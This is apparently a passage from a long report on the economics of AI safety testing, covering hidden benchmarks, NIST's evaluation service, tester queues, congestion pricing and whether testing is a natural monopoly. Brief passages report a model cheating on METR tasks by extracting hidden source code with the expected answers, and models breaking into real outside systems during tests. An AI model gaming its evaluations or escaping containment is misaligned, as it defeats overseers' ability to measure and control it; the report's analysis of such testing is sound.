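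Esposito and Zhang assume both effects in their model and do not measure them. They accept that open questions make results easier to reproduce, but their equation leaves out the benefit of letting outsiders find mistakes. Three reviewers from a group of 93 software developers checked each task in SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, but many faulty tasks still got through. If a sealed test had the same faults, readers would see only that models did badly on it and might conclude that it was hard.

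A keeper can get some of this benefit without publishing live questions, by letting auditors inspect them under a confidentiality agreement and releasing old questions when it retires them. Both steps carry risks, since auditors might leak the live questions and developers can see from the retired ones what the next will look like. For high-stakes tests these risks seem worth taking. The Arena dispute supports Esposito and Zhang at least on procedures. All five of Singh and colleagues' main recommendations concern the site's rules and what it discloses about them, and none requires it to publish its prompts.

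### A hidden test run by government

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a grading service that NIST opened in July 2026, is a hidden test. There are two ways to take part (NIST, 2026). A data provider supplies a dataset that others can't get and a task to perform on it, and learns how leading models handle the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so the questions need not pass through the developer's servers. NIST says it protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive material.

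NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which combine images and text:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curation of human genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognition of public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs misses against false alarms |

NIST posts results for all submitted systems, listing the organisation, the model's name, the task, the score and its uncertainty. This addresses the problem at Chatbot Arena, because a company can't hide 26 poor scores and a reader who sees 27 entries can discount the best one. The scores still reveal information about the hidden questions, however. NIST's road map has a first-come, first-served queue with no cap on repeat entries, although NIST could set one in its participation agreement.

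AITE is still small. It launched with results from a single example model, and NIST warns that scores on its tasks may not predict performance on other tasks well. None of the three tests concerns a dangerous capability such as help with biological weapons. AITE is a working design for a public hidden test, but it is not yet clear that leading developers will use it.

Another NIST project is meant for cases where the owners of the data or the model won't hand them over even to a government laboratory. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reports a research agreement, signed in March, between its AI testing centre and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing across organisations. OpenMined's PySyft lets a tester send a computation to where the data is stored and receive only the approved result. If this works for frontier models, it would make contamination less likely. But the approved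 result would still be a score and would leak information as any score does, so the keeper would still have to limit how many results it releases.

### Who could manage the commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had managed a common-pool resource without a private owner or state control, although many economists had thought one or the other was necessary. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the conditions these communities shared. The lasting arrangements had clear limits on who could use the resource and how much. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 allowed households to send only as many cows to the shared pasture as they could feed over the winter. Users, or people answerable to them, watched for cheating, and penalties started small and rose with repeated offences.

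Limits on use are the easiest of these to apply to a hidden test. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each developer at most three private variants at once. The limit has to apply to the whole company, because a company could otherwise get around it by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

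Private test operators already monitor developers and impose sanctions. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version of the model to the site. LMArena now requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test early is identical to the one they will release. If the two turn out to differ, it removes the model from the ranking until it can test the model again (Arena 2026). Removal is a heavier penalty than a provisional score, so the system is close to the ladder of penalties that Ostrom observed.

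None of this required a state, but Ostrom's villagers had good reason to preserve their pasture because they would need it the next year. An AI developer whose model does well on a worn-out test may prefer to keep using that test, and much of the loss falls on the customers and regulators who rely on the scores. The test's keeper therefore needs to be independent of developers.

A private keeper can also be independent, but it has its own incentives. LMArena shows visitors the strongest models more often because this makes the site better to use, which also gives the developers of those models more data. Outsiders had to collect samples from the site to estimate how unevenly it shared that data.

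A government keeper would not automatically have stronger sanctions. AITE is voluntary, so NIST can refuse to test a company that breaks its rules, as Arena can, but it would need new legal powers to make a company submit a model. Public funding has a clearer advantage in replacing questions. A keeper has to buy new ones continually, and if developers pay it for each test, it loses income whenever it enforces a limit on use. A government grant, or an endowment from a donor with no stake in the results, would remove that conflict.

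## Queues for testers, computing power and model access

A tester with fresh hidden questions still needs staff, processors and time with the model. All of these are rival, and developers mostly want them in the few weeks before a release. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and they reached its prompt limit before they could finish a large test.

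### Days instead of weeks

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers have often had much less time, sometimes only a week.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. METR (2026) later reported that it had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and three weeks after that METR (2026) reported the same for Claude Opus 5.5.

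| Model | Release | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
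| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

For many models, nobody disclosed a period, so the disclosed periods may not be typical. They show no steady decline, but all are shorter than the European code recommends.

Charnock and colleagues write that testers given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to set a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tasks were too easy. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would need more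 time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Releases also come close together. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, the day after it published its summary on Opus 5.5, so its work on the two models probably overlapped.

Some testers have more trouble finding skilled people than money. By August 2026 METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, while Congress gave the US testing centre at most $10 million for the year. New models also need more of skilled testers' attention. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR could not have identified the honest runs by adding processors. When METR tried to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete half the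 time, it got about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

A specialist working for one developer is also unavailable to the others. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or 24 person-months of work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Even so, safety researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

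The pool of testers shrinks further if they must have no ties to developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. The companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to the work.

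It is unclear how much of this is a queue in the economist's sense. Developers choose both the release date and the day they hand over the model, so a tight schedule can leave a short testing window even if testers have no other work. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows and limited connections both result from access being voluntary. The published testing periods don't show how many requests testers turned down. But the shared connection is clearly congested, because each tester's prompts use up an allowance that the others need.

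### What one more request costs the others

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou imagined two roads between the same places, one better but easily crowded. Drivers fill the better road until it is no quicker than the other. Taxing it would move a few drivers to the worse road, where they would lose little, and speed up everyone who stayed. From the 1950s, William Vickrey applied this reasoning to New York's subway and to city streets. He argued that each traveller should pay for the delay they cause others, which means higher charges at busy times.

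Suppose a testing facility completes 4 assessments a month on average, so that each takes about a week, and receives 3 requests a month. If μ is the number it can complete and λ the number of requests, the mean time from request to result is

1/(μ − λ) = 1/(4 − 3) = 1 month,

which consists of one week of testing and three weeks of waiting. With 3.6 requests a month, the mean time is 1/0.4 = 2.5 months. A 20 per cent rise in requests has made it two and a half times as long.

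The average number of models at the facility, waiting or under test, is λ/(μ − λ). To find what one more request adds to everybody's time, differentiate this with respect to λ:

μ/(μ − λ)² = 4/1² = 4 months

The developer who makes the request bears 1 of these months, and the other developers bear 3 between them. A single extra request has this effect. A fourth request every month would leave no slack, and the queue would grow without limit.

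| Requests a month | Share of time the facility is busy | Mean time to a result | Delay one more request adds for others | Results that take over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 1 month | 3 months | 37% |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 months | 22.5 months | 67% |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 months | 95 months | 82% |

The last column matters wherever testers have a fixed period, such as the 30-day access period in US Executive Order 14409.

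These formulas describe a facility that has been running for a long time, handles one model at a time in order of arrival and turns nobody away. They assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most tests are short and a few are very long. If every test took exactly a week, the wait would halve and the mean time would fall to about 0.6 months. If releases were bunched, so that the gaps between requests had twice the variance the formulas assume, the mean time would rise to about 1.4 months, by a standard approximation. Testers today rarely make developers wait, though. They fit the work into the time they have, so crowding makes tests shallower more than it delays them.

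Without a charge, a developer considers only its own wait, not the delay its request causes others. If a month's delay costs each developer £100,000, the right charge when 3 requests arrive each month is £300,000, because that is the total cost of one more request to the other developers. Some developers would pay, and others would return in a quieter month or go elsewhere.

The charge can also vary by date. In 1969 Vickrey analysed a bottleneck that many drivers want to pass at the same time. A toll that rises towards the busiest moment and falls afterwards spreads the drivers out. If the drivers are alike, they pay in tolls roughly what they would have lost by queuing. A testing facility could likewise charge more in the weeks when several developers plan to release models.

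Testing earlier would also spread out the work, so that less of it falls in the last few days before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues on safety grounds that outsiders should examine models throughout development, since a model can do serious harm inside the company before any release. This would take more specialist hours in total, as Apollo's six-person team shows.

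Congestion alone doesn't justify public ownership. Frank Knight replied to Pigou in 1924 that a private owner of the better of two roads would charge the same toll Pigou wanted the state to impose. This holds as long as drivers can take the other road, which stops the owner from charging more. The owner of the only testing facility could charge more because its users would have no alternative.

### One queue instead of two

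Suppose there are two of these facilities, each able to complete 4 assessments a month and receiving 3 requests. At any given time one may have a queue while the other has nothing to do. If they merge and the combined staff work on one model at a time, finishing each twice as fast, the mean time falls from 1 month to

1/(8 − 6) = half a month.

Two teams that work separately but take models from a single queue do almost as well, at 0.57 months. Their tests still take a week each, but no team sits idle while a model waits.

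Alternatively, the merged facility can cut costs by keeping the mean time at 1 month, which requires capacity for only 7 assessments instead of 8.

Pooling works best if the staff are interchangeable, and in AI testing they often aren't. An idle biologist can't take over a test of hacking skills, so a merged institute may have several separate queues. Processors are much easier to pool, because the same machine can run a biology test and then a coding test. A single queue can also leave a quick check stuck behind a month-long investigation. And if the facility shuts down after a security breach, every developer loses its tester at once.

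Testers can also get more out of the connection they share if they can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. Without this access, they normally have to ask the same question many times to learn how often the model gives a certain answer. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities give equally precise results from fewer runs. Providing them takes little processor time, although it could help someone work out how the developer built the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that deeper access can't fully replace testing time, because testers need time to use it.

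### How much of the cost fees would cover

A congestion charge brings in money, and under certain conditions it brings in exactly enough. Herbert Mohring and Mitchell Harwitz showed this for roads in 1962. Let K be capacity, c the cost of each unit of it and v the cost of a month's delay to one user. They assumed that the time T depends only on how full the road is, λ/K. The best charge equals the delay that one more user imposes on the others:

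charge = v × (λ/K) × T′(λ/K)

It is worth adding capacity until the delay that another unit would save is worth no more than the unit costs:

v × (λ/K)² × T′(λ/K) = c

Multiplying both sides of the second equation by K gives λ × charge = cK. The left side is total revenue and the right side is the total cost of capacity, so the charges cover the cost of the road's capacity without a subsidy.

The proof requires constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the capacity costs twice as much and serves twice the traffic equally well. The testing facility doesn't meet the second part, since doubling both capacity and requests halved the time. The best charge is v × λ/(μ − λ)², and the best capacity is the one at which this expression equals c, so the fee for each request equals the cost of one unit of capacity. With 3 requests a month and a capacity of 4, fees cover the cost of three of the four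 units.

If delay costs £100,000 a month and each unit of capacity costs £300,000 a month, the best capacity is 4. It costs £1.2 million a month, and fees bring in £900,000. The share of the cost that fees cover always equals the share of time that the facility is busy, so the remaining quarter is the cost of the idle time that keeps waits short. A larger facility needs proportionally less idle time. At the same prices, the best facility for 6 requests a month covers 81 per cent of its capacity costs from fees, and the best one for 30 requests covers 90 per cent. Fixed costs, such as the cost of writing the tests, add to the shortfall.

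Fees can also bring in far more than the facility costs to run. If requests rise to 3.6 a month and capacity stays at 4, the charge that matches the delay is £2.25 million. If developers kept coming at that price, the facility would collect £8.1 million a month against costs of £1.2 million. This surplus suggests the facility should expand, but an owner who keeps the money has a reason not to expand it. A public owner, or a regulator who caps profits, could insist on the expansion.

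On these figures, fees could pay for most of a busy facility's capacity, and public money would have to cover the rest. But this holds only if developers pay rather than skip the test, and most of them could skip it. METR tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under unpaid agreements, and Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies to get any access. As long as testing is voluntary, a high charge is likely to do more to reduce testing than to raise money.

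### Which model should go first

A congestion charge gives the next slot to whoever will pay most for it. This works on a road because the driver gets most of the benefit of the journey. It would work less well for safety tests, which mostly benefit people outside the company paying for the slot.

A developer with a popular chatbot might lose £1 million from a month's delay, while a much smaller developer planning to publish a model with strong biology skills might lose £50,000. If the charge is £300,000, only the chatbot gets tested, although the biology model may be far more dangerous and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. A subsidy for small developers would only partly fix this, because a developer's size doesn't determine how risky its model is. A pooled industry fund would separate payment from the decision about what to test.

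The alternative is to test in order of risk. Under a rule that David Cox and Walter Smith published in 1961, the job with the highest cost of delay per week of work goes first. For safety tests, the cost of delay should include the expected harm to the public. Suppose one of the three monthly requests concerns a high-risk model, and staff always test that model next, without interrupting a test already under way.

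| Rule | High-risk model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 1 month | 1 month |
| High-risk model goes next | 0.5 months | 1.25 months |
| Capacity of 1.5 set aside for high-risk models | 2 months | 2 months |
| Order of arrival, with capacity raised from 4 to 5 | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |

Giving the dangerous model priority halves its time and delays the others by about a week each. Strictly separate capacity is worse for everyone because it undoes the gain from pooling. Booking slots in advance is more useful if the facility can give unclaimed slots to the next developer in line. Bookings also smooth out demand. If the 3 requests arrived at even intervals, the mean time would fall from 1 month to about 0.55 months. But developers would have to keep to their dates, and a model that isn't ready wastes its slot.

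Ranking models by risk requires a rough estimate of the risk before the test. The AI Security Institute's tiers help because a few days of automated testing can show which models need weeks of expert attention. The developer's own test results also help, as does knowing whether it plans to publish the model for anyone to download. But developers might exaggerate the risk to move up the queue or understate it to avoid scrutiny.

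Priority also conflicts with the open access that Frischmann recommends for infrastructure, under which everyone in a community can use a resource regardless of who they are or what they want it for. This rule works well for published results, which never run out, but at a facility that is busy 90 per cent of the time, it would sometimes make a dangerous model wait behind a harmless one.

Spare capacity makes these choices easier. At 3.6 requests a month, raising capacity from 4 to 5 cuts the mean time from 2.5 months to about three weeks. Between models, the extra staff could write new questions or rerun old tests for comparison, and put that work aside when a model arrived. Charges alone would not pay for this spare capacity, so it is reasonable for a government to fund it. It would help less in a case like Claude Opus 4.6, where British testers had three working days. More testers could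 have worked in parallel, but a new experiment that takes weeks to develop would still have come too late.

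## Whether one facility is cheaper than several

Merging two testing facilities shortens their queues. It may also save money, because much of what a facility pays for costs the same whether it tests five models a year or fifty. If so, testing is a natural monopoly. To put the condition exactly, write C(q) for the cost of carrying out q tests. However one divides the work into a and b,

C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b)

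Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, distinguishes it from economies of scale, which exist when average cost falls as output grows. If average cost keeps falling up to the amount customers want, one supplier is always cheapest. But one supplier can still be cheapest after average cost has begun to rise. In Joskow's example, the total cost of producing q units is C = 1 + q², so average cost is lowest at q = 1. At q = 1.2 a single firm spends 2.44, slightly more per unit than at q = 1, but two firms making 0.6 each would spend 2.72 in total because each has to pay the fixed cost of 1. Two firms become cheaper only when q passes √2 (about 1.41). A testing centre that has grown past its most efficient size may therefore still cost less than two smaller ones.

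Economies of scope exist when one supplier can make two different products more cheaply than two specialised suppliers could. A biology test and a hacking test can share a guarded building and a legal agreement with the developer. But one can also hinder the other, for example if the secrecy rules for biology slow down the hacking specialists. Joskow gives a cost function for which doubling the output of both products less than doubles the cost, yet two specialised firms are cheaper than one firm making both. Testing could likewise be a natural monopoly within each subject without being one across all subjects.

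### Costs that a second site would pay again

| Cost | Grows with the number of tests? | Does splitting the work between two sites raise the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing hidden questions | No | Only if each site writes its own |
| Writing the harness | No | No, if the first site shares it |
| Secure premises | Not until they are full | Yes |
| Security clearances | Slightly | Yes, if each site needs its own cleared staff |
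| Containment | Slightly | Yes |
| Running the model | Yes | No |
| Specialists' time on each model | Yes | No |

A fixed cost favours a single site only if a second site would have to pay it again. The British institute gives away Inspect, its testing software, so the cost of writing such software is no reason to have only one tester. Hidden test questions are also free to copy, but each additional site that holds them is another place they could leak from.

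Containment means keeping a model inside its test environment. In 2026, several developers confirmed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests, in some cases because a mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. A site that runs such tests needs isolated networks, monitoring software, a fast way to stop the model, and staff who check that all of this works. Most of this cost is the same whether the site runs one test a year or twenty.

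Each new site is also another place where somebody can set up a network wrongly. If each site has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting a model escape, however many tests it runs, opening a second site raises the overall chance from 2 to almost 4 per cent. But if the risk comes from individual runs, dividing the same runs between two sites doesn't change the overall risk. Strict containment matters most for tests in which the model acts through software tools. Tests with written questions need much less containment, and many organisations can run them.

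### What the runs cost

The best public figures on running costs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It reports a total cost of $40,000 for 21,730 runs, each an attempt by one agent at one task, or less than $2 per run on average. Its harness spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts the time from weeks to hours.

Costs vary widely around that average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single programming task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending mainly on the model's price and the software around it. Running one agent through the benchmarks he studied typically cost about $800. His total of $46,000 is the sum of costs recorded on the leaderboard itself, which had grown since its first paper. It does not represent a second round of spending on the same tests, although Hugging Face describes it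 as an independent reproduction.

Even this budget leaves large gaps. By October 2026 the leaderboard's data covered 29,923 runs and 54 models, but only nine models had results on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes such gaps to the cost of testing agents. Most results also come from a single attempt. Repeating the original set eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost about $320,000, according to figures Hugging Face published in April 2026.

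Shortening the tests helps less than it used to. For static tests, in which a model answers a question and stops, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ndzomga's method keeps the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents solved, because tasks that almost all agents solve or fail are little use for comparing them. In his hardest trial, the best shortened tests still put about 90 per cent of pairs of agents in the right order, but they were much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full test. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, since a government mainly wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, and it can't learn that from a ranking. Nobody has a general way to shorten tests in which the agent has to train models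 of its own. One such test, MLE-Bench, is a set of 75 data-science competitions and costs about $5,500 to run once.

Meanwhile, each task is getting more expensive because models can work for longer. In 2025 the company Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and only about $2,400 testing more than 80 other models, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. Longer work raises the cost of testing agents even more. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week's work.

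A tester can save money by stopping the agent early, but the result may then badly understate what the agent can do. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The bill is still manageable at the higher limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average at about $10 a run, so attempting 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000. If runs of a billion tokens cost 20 times as much, the same test would cost $200,000.

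Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, says that thorough testing of current models costs millions of dollars a year, while the price of reaching a given score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Waiting for the price to fall would therefore be cheaper, but a tester who waits learns about a dangerous ability only when many other people can afford to use it.

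### Thirty million dollars or fifty

Suppose a testing site has fixed costs of $20m a year and each test costs another $0.5m, mostly for specialists' time. One site can carry out 20 tests for

20 + 20 × 0.5 = $30m

Two sites that do 10 tests each would cost 2 × (20 + 10 × 0.5) = $50m. The single site saves $20m, which is the fixed cost of the second site. If $12m of that fixed cost is for questions and software that the second site could copy, two sites would cost $38m and the single site would save only $8m.

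A higher cost per test doesn't change the saving in dollars, because the model runs cost the same wherever they take place. It does make the saving a smaller part of the total:

| Cost per test | One site | Two sites | Saved by having one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | $30m | $50m | 40% |
| $2m | $60m | $80m | 25% |
| $5m | $120m | $140m | 14% |

Testing remains a natural monopoly in every row, but in the bottom row a second tester would raise a government's total cost by a sixth. Running more tests would also reduce the percentage that a second tester adds to the total. Higher fixed costs would increase it, and some fixed costs are likely to rise because questions hard enough for new models take more effort to write.

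The cost condition fails only if tests become more expensive as one site does more of them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory reaches capacity, a rival may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first factory's owner could. A testing site could also run out of room, but it is more likely to run out of specialists. A second site would not relieve that shortage, because it would recruit from the same small group.

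Goldstein and Salib write about a different market, that for general-purpose AI models. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that training a model costs a lot and answering one more query costs little, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as queries increase. Goldstein and Salib reply that fixed costs matter only in relation to demand. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1bn for GPT-5 with roughly $5bn for running ChatGPT and more than $10bn in revenue. They add that rivals can soon train a model nearly as good for much less.

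Neither side's answer settles the question for testing. In the example above, the fixed cost is twice the total cost of running the tests, but in Goldstein and Salib's figures it is a fifth. By their standard, testing therefore looks much more like a natural monopoly than model development does. Cheap imitation is also less useful to a tester, because a result that arrives six months after a model's release is too late to stop the release.

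The two markets affect each other through the number of models. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find parts of the AI supply chain highly concentrated. If only two or three developers remained, testers would probably have fewer models to spread their fixed costs over, which would strengthen the case for a single site. That site would also depend on very few companies for access.

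### Covering the fixed cost

A single site is cheapest, but it may not be able to cover its costs from fees. Suppose ten of its 20 customers value a test at $2.4m each and the other ten at $1m. Together the tests are worth $34m and cost $30m, so the site is worth running. The obvious fee is the average cost, $1.5m, but the ten customers who value a test at $1m won't pay that. Serving the other ten costs $25m, or $2.5m each, which is more than a test is worth to them, so they leave too and the site closes.

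If the site charges only the $0.5m that each test adds to its costs, all 20 customers come, but fees bring in $10m and leave a gap of $20m. The economist Harold Hotelling argued in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938, reprinted 1990) that the state should fill such gaps. He proposed that railways, waterworks and power plants sell at marginal cost, and that taxes on incomes, inheritances and land values cover their fixed costs. Prices above marginal cost, he reasoned, turn away people who would pay what their own use costs.

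Ronald Coase replied in 1946. According to the Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023), one of his objections was that nobody would ever find out whether customers valued the service enough to cover its full cost. In the example, the site is worth running because the tests are worth $34m. If they were worth only $28m, it would not be worth running, but it would be just as busy as long as every customer was still willing to pay $0.5m. Coase also objected that the subsidy takes money from taxpayers and gives it to customers, which is awkward when those customers include some of the world's richest companies. If taxes again cost the economy an extra 20 per cent of what they raise, the $20m subsidy costs another $4m, which cancels the entire net benefit.

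These objections are weaker for safety tests than for railways, because safety tests mostly benefit people other than the developers. The subsidy therefore partly pays for taxpayers' own protection, and a full-cost fee would show only what the tests are worth to developers. Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, likewise conclude from the history of this debate that the case for marginal-cost pricing can depend on the industry.

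Charging customers different prices can sometimes close the gap without a subsidy. If the site charges the ten keener customers $2.2m and the others $0.8m, it collects exactly $30m and nobody leaves. The general rule, which economists call Ramsey pricing, applies when the demands of different groups are independent:

(p − c) / p = k / η

Here p is the price a group pays, c is the marginal cost, and η is the percentage by which the group's demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. The number k is the same for every group, and the site sets it just high enough to cover its fixed costs. Groups that would hardly cut their use therefore pay the largest mark-up. A developer about to release its main product might pay several times as much as a university. Joskow points out that an unregulated monopolist would also charge more to those who can't easily leave, but its prices would be higher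 overall, so someone has to check the overall price level. If testing is voluntary, that also limits how high any fee can go.

Coase preferred a charge in several parts. If five developers each need four tests a year, the site could charge each one $4m for membership and $0.5m per test. This raises the full $30m, and a member considering one more test pays only what that test costs. The membership fee would keep out a small developer with a single model. The site could offer such a developer a lower fee and a higher price per test, as long as those terms did not also attract the large developers.

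### Competition without a second site

Customers also need protection against a single tester that overcharges. In theory, the threat of competition can provide this. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that a monopolist in what they called a contestable market can charge no more than average cost. If it charged more, another firm would enter, undercut it and take all its customers. This works only if the newcomer's investment isn't sunk, meaning that it can leave and recover the money by selling the assets or using them for something else.

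A tester that leaves the market can recover some of its fixed costs more easily than others. Anyone can rent processors by the hour, so the market for running public benchmarks is fairly contestable. But a set of hidden biology questions has few other uses and loses value as people see it, and a containment system designed for one building is hard to sell. An established tester could therefore charge well above its costs for dangerous-capability tests before a rival found it worth entering.

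Harold Demsetz proposed in 1968 that where firms can't compete within a market, the government should auction the right to be the only supplier and award it to the firm that offers the lowest price. Joskow thinks this suits services such as rubbish collection, where the winner can move its lorries to another town if it loses the next auction. It suits industries with large sunk costs much less. Oliver Williamson observed in 1976 that a long contract can't cover every future change, while a short one gives the supplier little reason to invest in anything that lasts. The existing supplier also knows more about the costs than any challenger. Many American cities awarded gas, electricity and telephone franchises in this way, and many of the contracts broke down when conditions changed. By 1920 more than two-thirds of the states had set up commissions to regulate these companies instead. Cable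 television franchises seem to have avoided the worst of these problems.

An auction for AI testing would work better if the government owned the building, the containment system and the test questions, and invited bids only to operate them. The operator would then have little to lose when its contract ended. But a bidder can always cut its price by testing less thoroughly, and nobody can easily see how many dangerous models a tester has missed, so an auction on price alone would be a poor way to choose an operator.

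### What a second opinion is worth

All these comparisons treat 20 tests as the same product, whether one site carries them out or two. But two verdicts on one model are worth more than one, because testers make mistakes. Suppose a site misses a dangerous model with probability 0.2. If another site tests the same model and its errors are independent, the probability that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Testing everything twice costs another $30m, consisting of $20m for the second site's fixed costs and $10m for its 20 tests. With one dangerous model a year, this prevents an average of 0.16 misses a year, so it pays if a miss costs more than

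30 / 0.16 = $187.5m

The calculation assumes that somebody acts on the warning, and it leaves out false alarms. If each site wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 19 harmless models, one site causes about one false alarm a year and two sites cause nearly two. Each false alarm might delay a release.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Two sites that set the same token limit will both underrate a model that needs longer to succeed. Both may also miss a dangerous ability because they use the same questions, or because the developer gave them the same limited form of access. If φ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both miss becomes

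0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16φ

| Correlation (φ) | Both sites miss | Testing twice pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $187.5m |
| 0.25 | 8% | $250m |
| 0.5 | 12% | $375m |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | $1,875m |

At a correlation of 1, the other site finds nothing new and its $30m is wasted. Nobody has published an estimate of this correlation, φ, for AI testers. Researchers could measure it by giving both teams models with deliberately planted dangerous abilities and counting how often both teams missed the same ones.

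The gain also depends on both sites testing the same model. If developers can choose between the sites, a second one may do harm, because a developer in a hurry will prefer the site that finds fewer problems. The sites would then have a reason to compete by being lenient.

A second site could save $12m by copying the first one's questions and software, but it would probably repeat more of the first site's errors, which may make it less valuable as a second opinion. Another option is a second team in the same building, with its own staff and questions. The table below assumes a correlation of 0.5 if the teams share questions and 0.25 if they don't.

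| Second tester | Extra cost | Misses prevented a year | Pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate site, shared questions | $18m | 0.08 | $225m |
| Separate site, own questions | $30m | 0.12 | $250m |
| Same site, own questions | $22m | 0.12 | $183m |

On these assumptions, two teams in one building are the best of the three arrangements if a second opinion is worth having. The premises and the containment system are expensive to duplicate and contribute little to independent judgement, which comes mainly from different people asking different questions. But both teams may report to the same director. If that person is under pressure to approve a model, or a developer cuts off the site's access, both opinions are lost. A separate site with its own questions costs $8m more a year. With one dangerous model a year and a miss that costs $1bn, the extra cost is worth paying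 if separate management would prevent at least 0.008 more misses a year, or one every 125 years.

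## The value of everyone using the same tests

Testers at separate sites can produce comparable results if they run the same test in the same way. Readers need other models' scores to judge whether solving 60 per cent of a set of tasks is good. A test therefore becomes more useful as testers run it on more models, which is a network externality like that of the telephone.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) sets out the economics of products that become more valuable as more people use them. Some of the gains are direct, as when a telephone lets its owner call more people. Others are indirect. A popular computer attracts more software, and the owner of a popular car can more easily find a mechanic who knows it. AI tests have both kinds of gain. The indirect gains arise because a widely used harness attracts people who write tasks for it and staff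 who know how to run it.

Test results form a larger network when testers score models the same way. If they score ten models by one method, they can compare 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If they score five models one way and five another, they can compare only 20 pairs for the same amount of work. An eleventh model scored by the common method adds ten comparisons and a twelfth adds eleven, and most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for the run.

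### Thirty points from a change of harness

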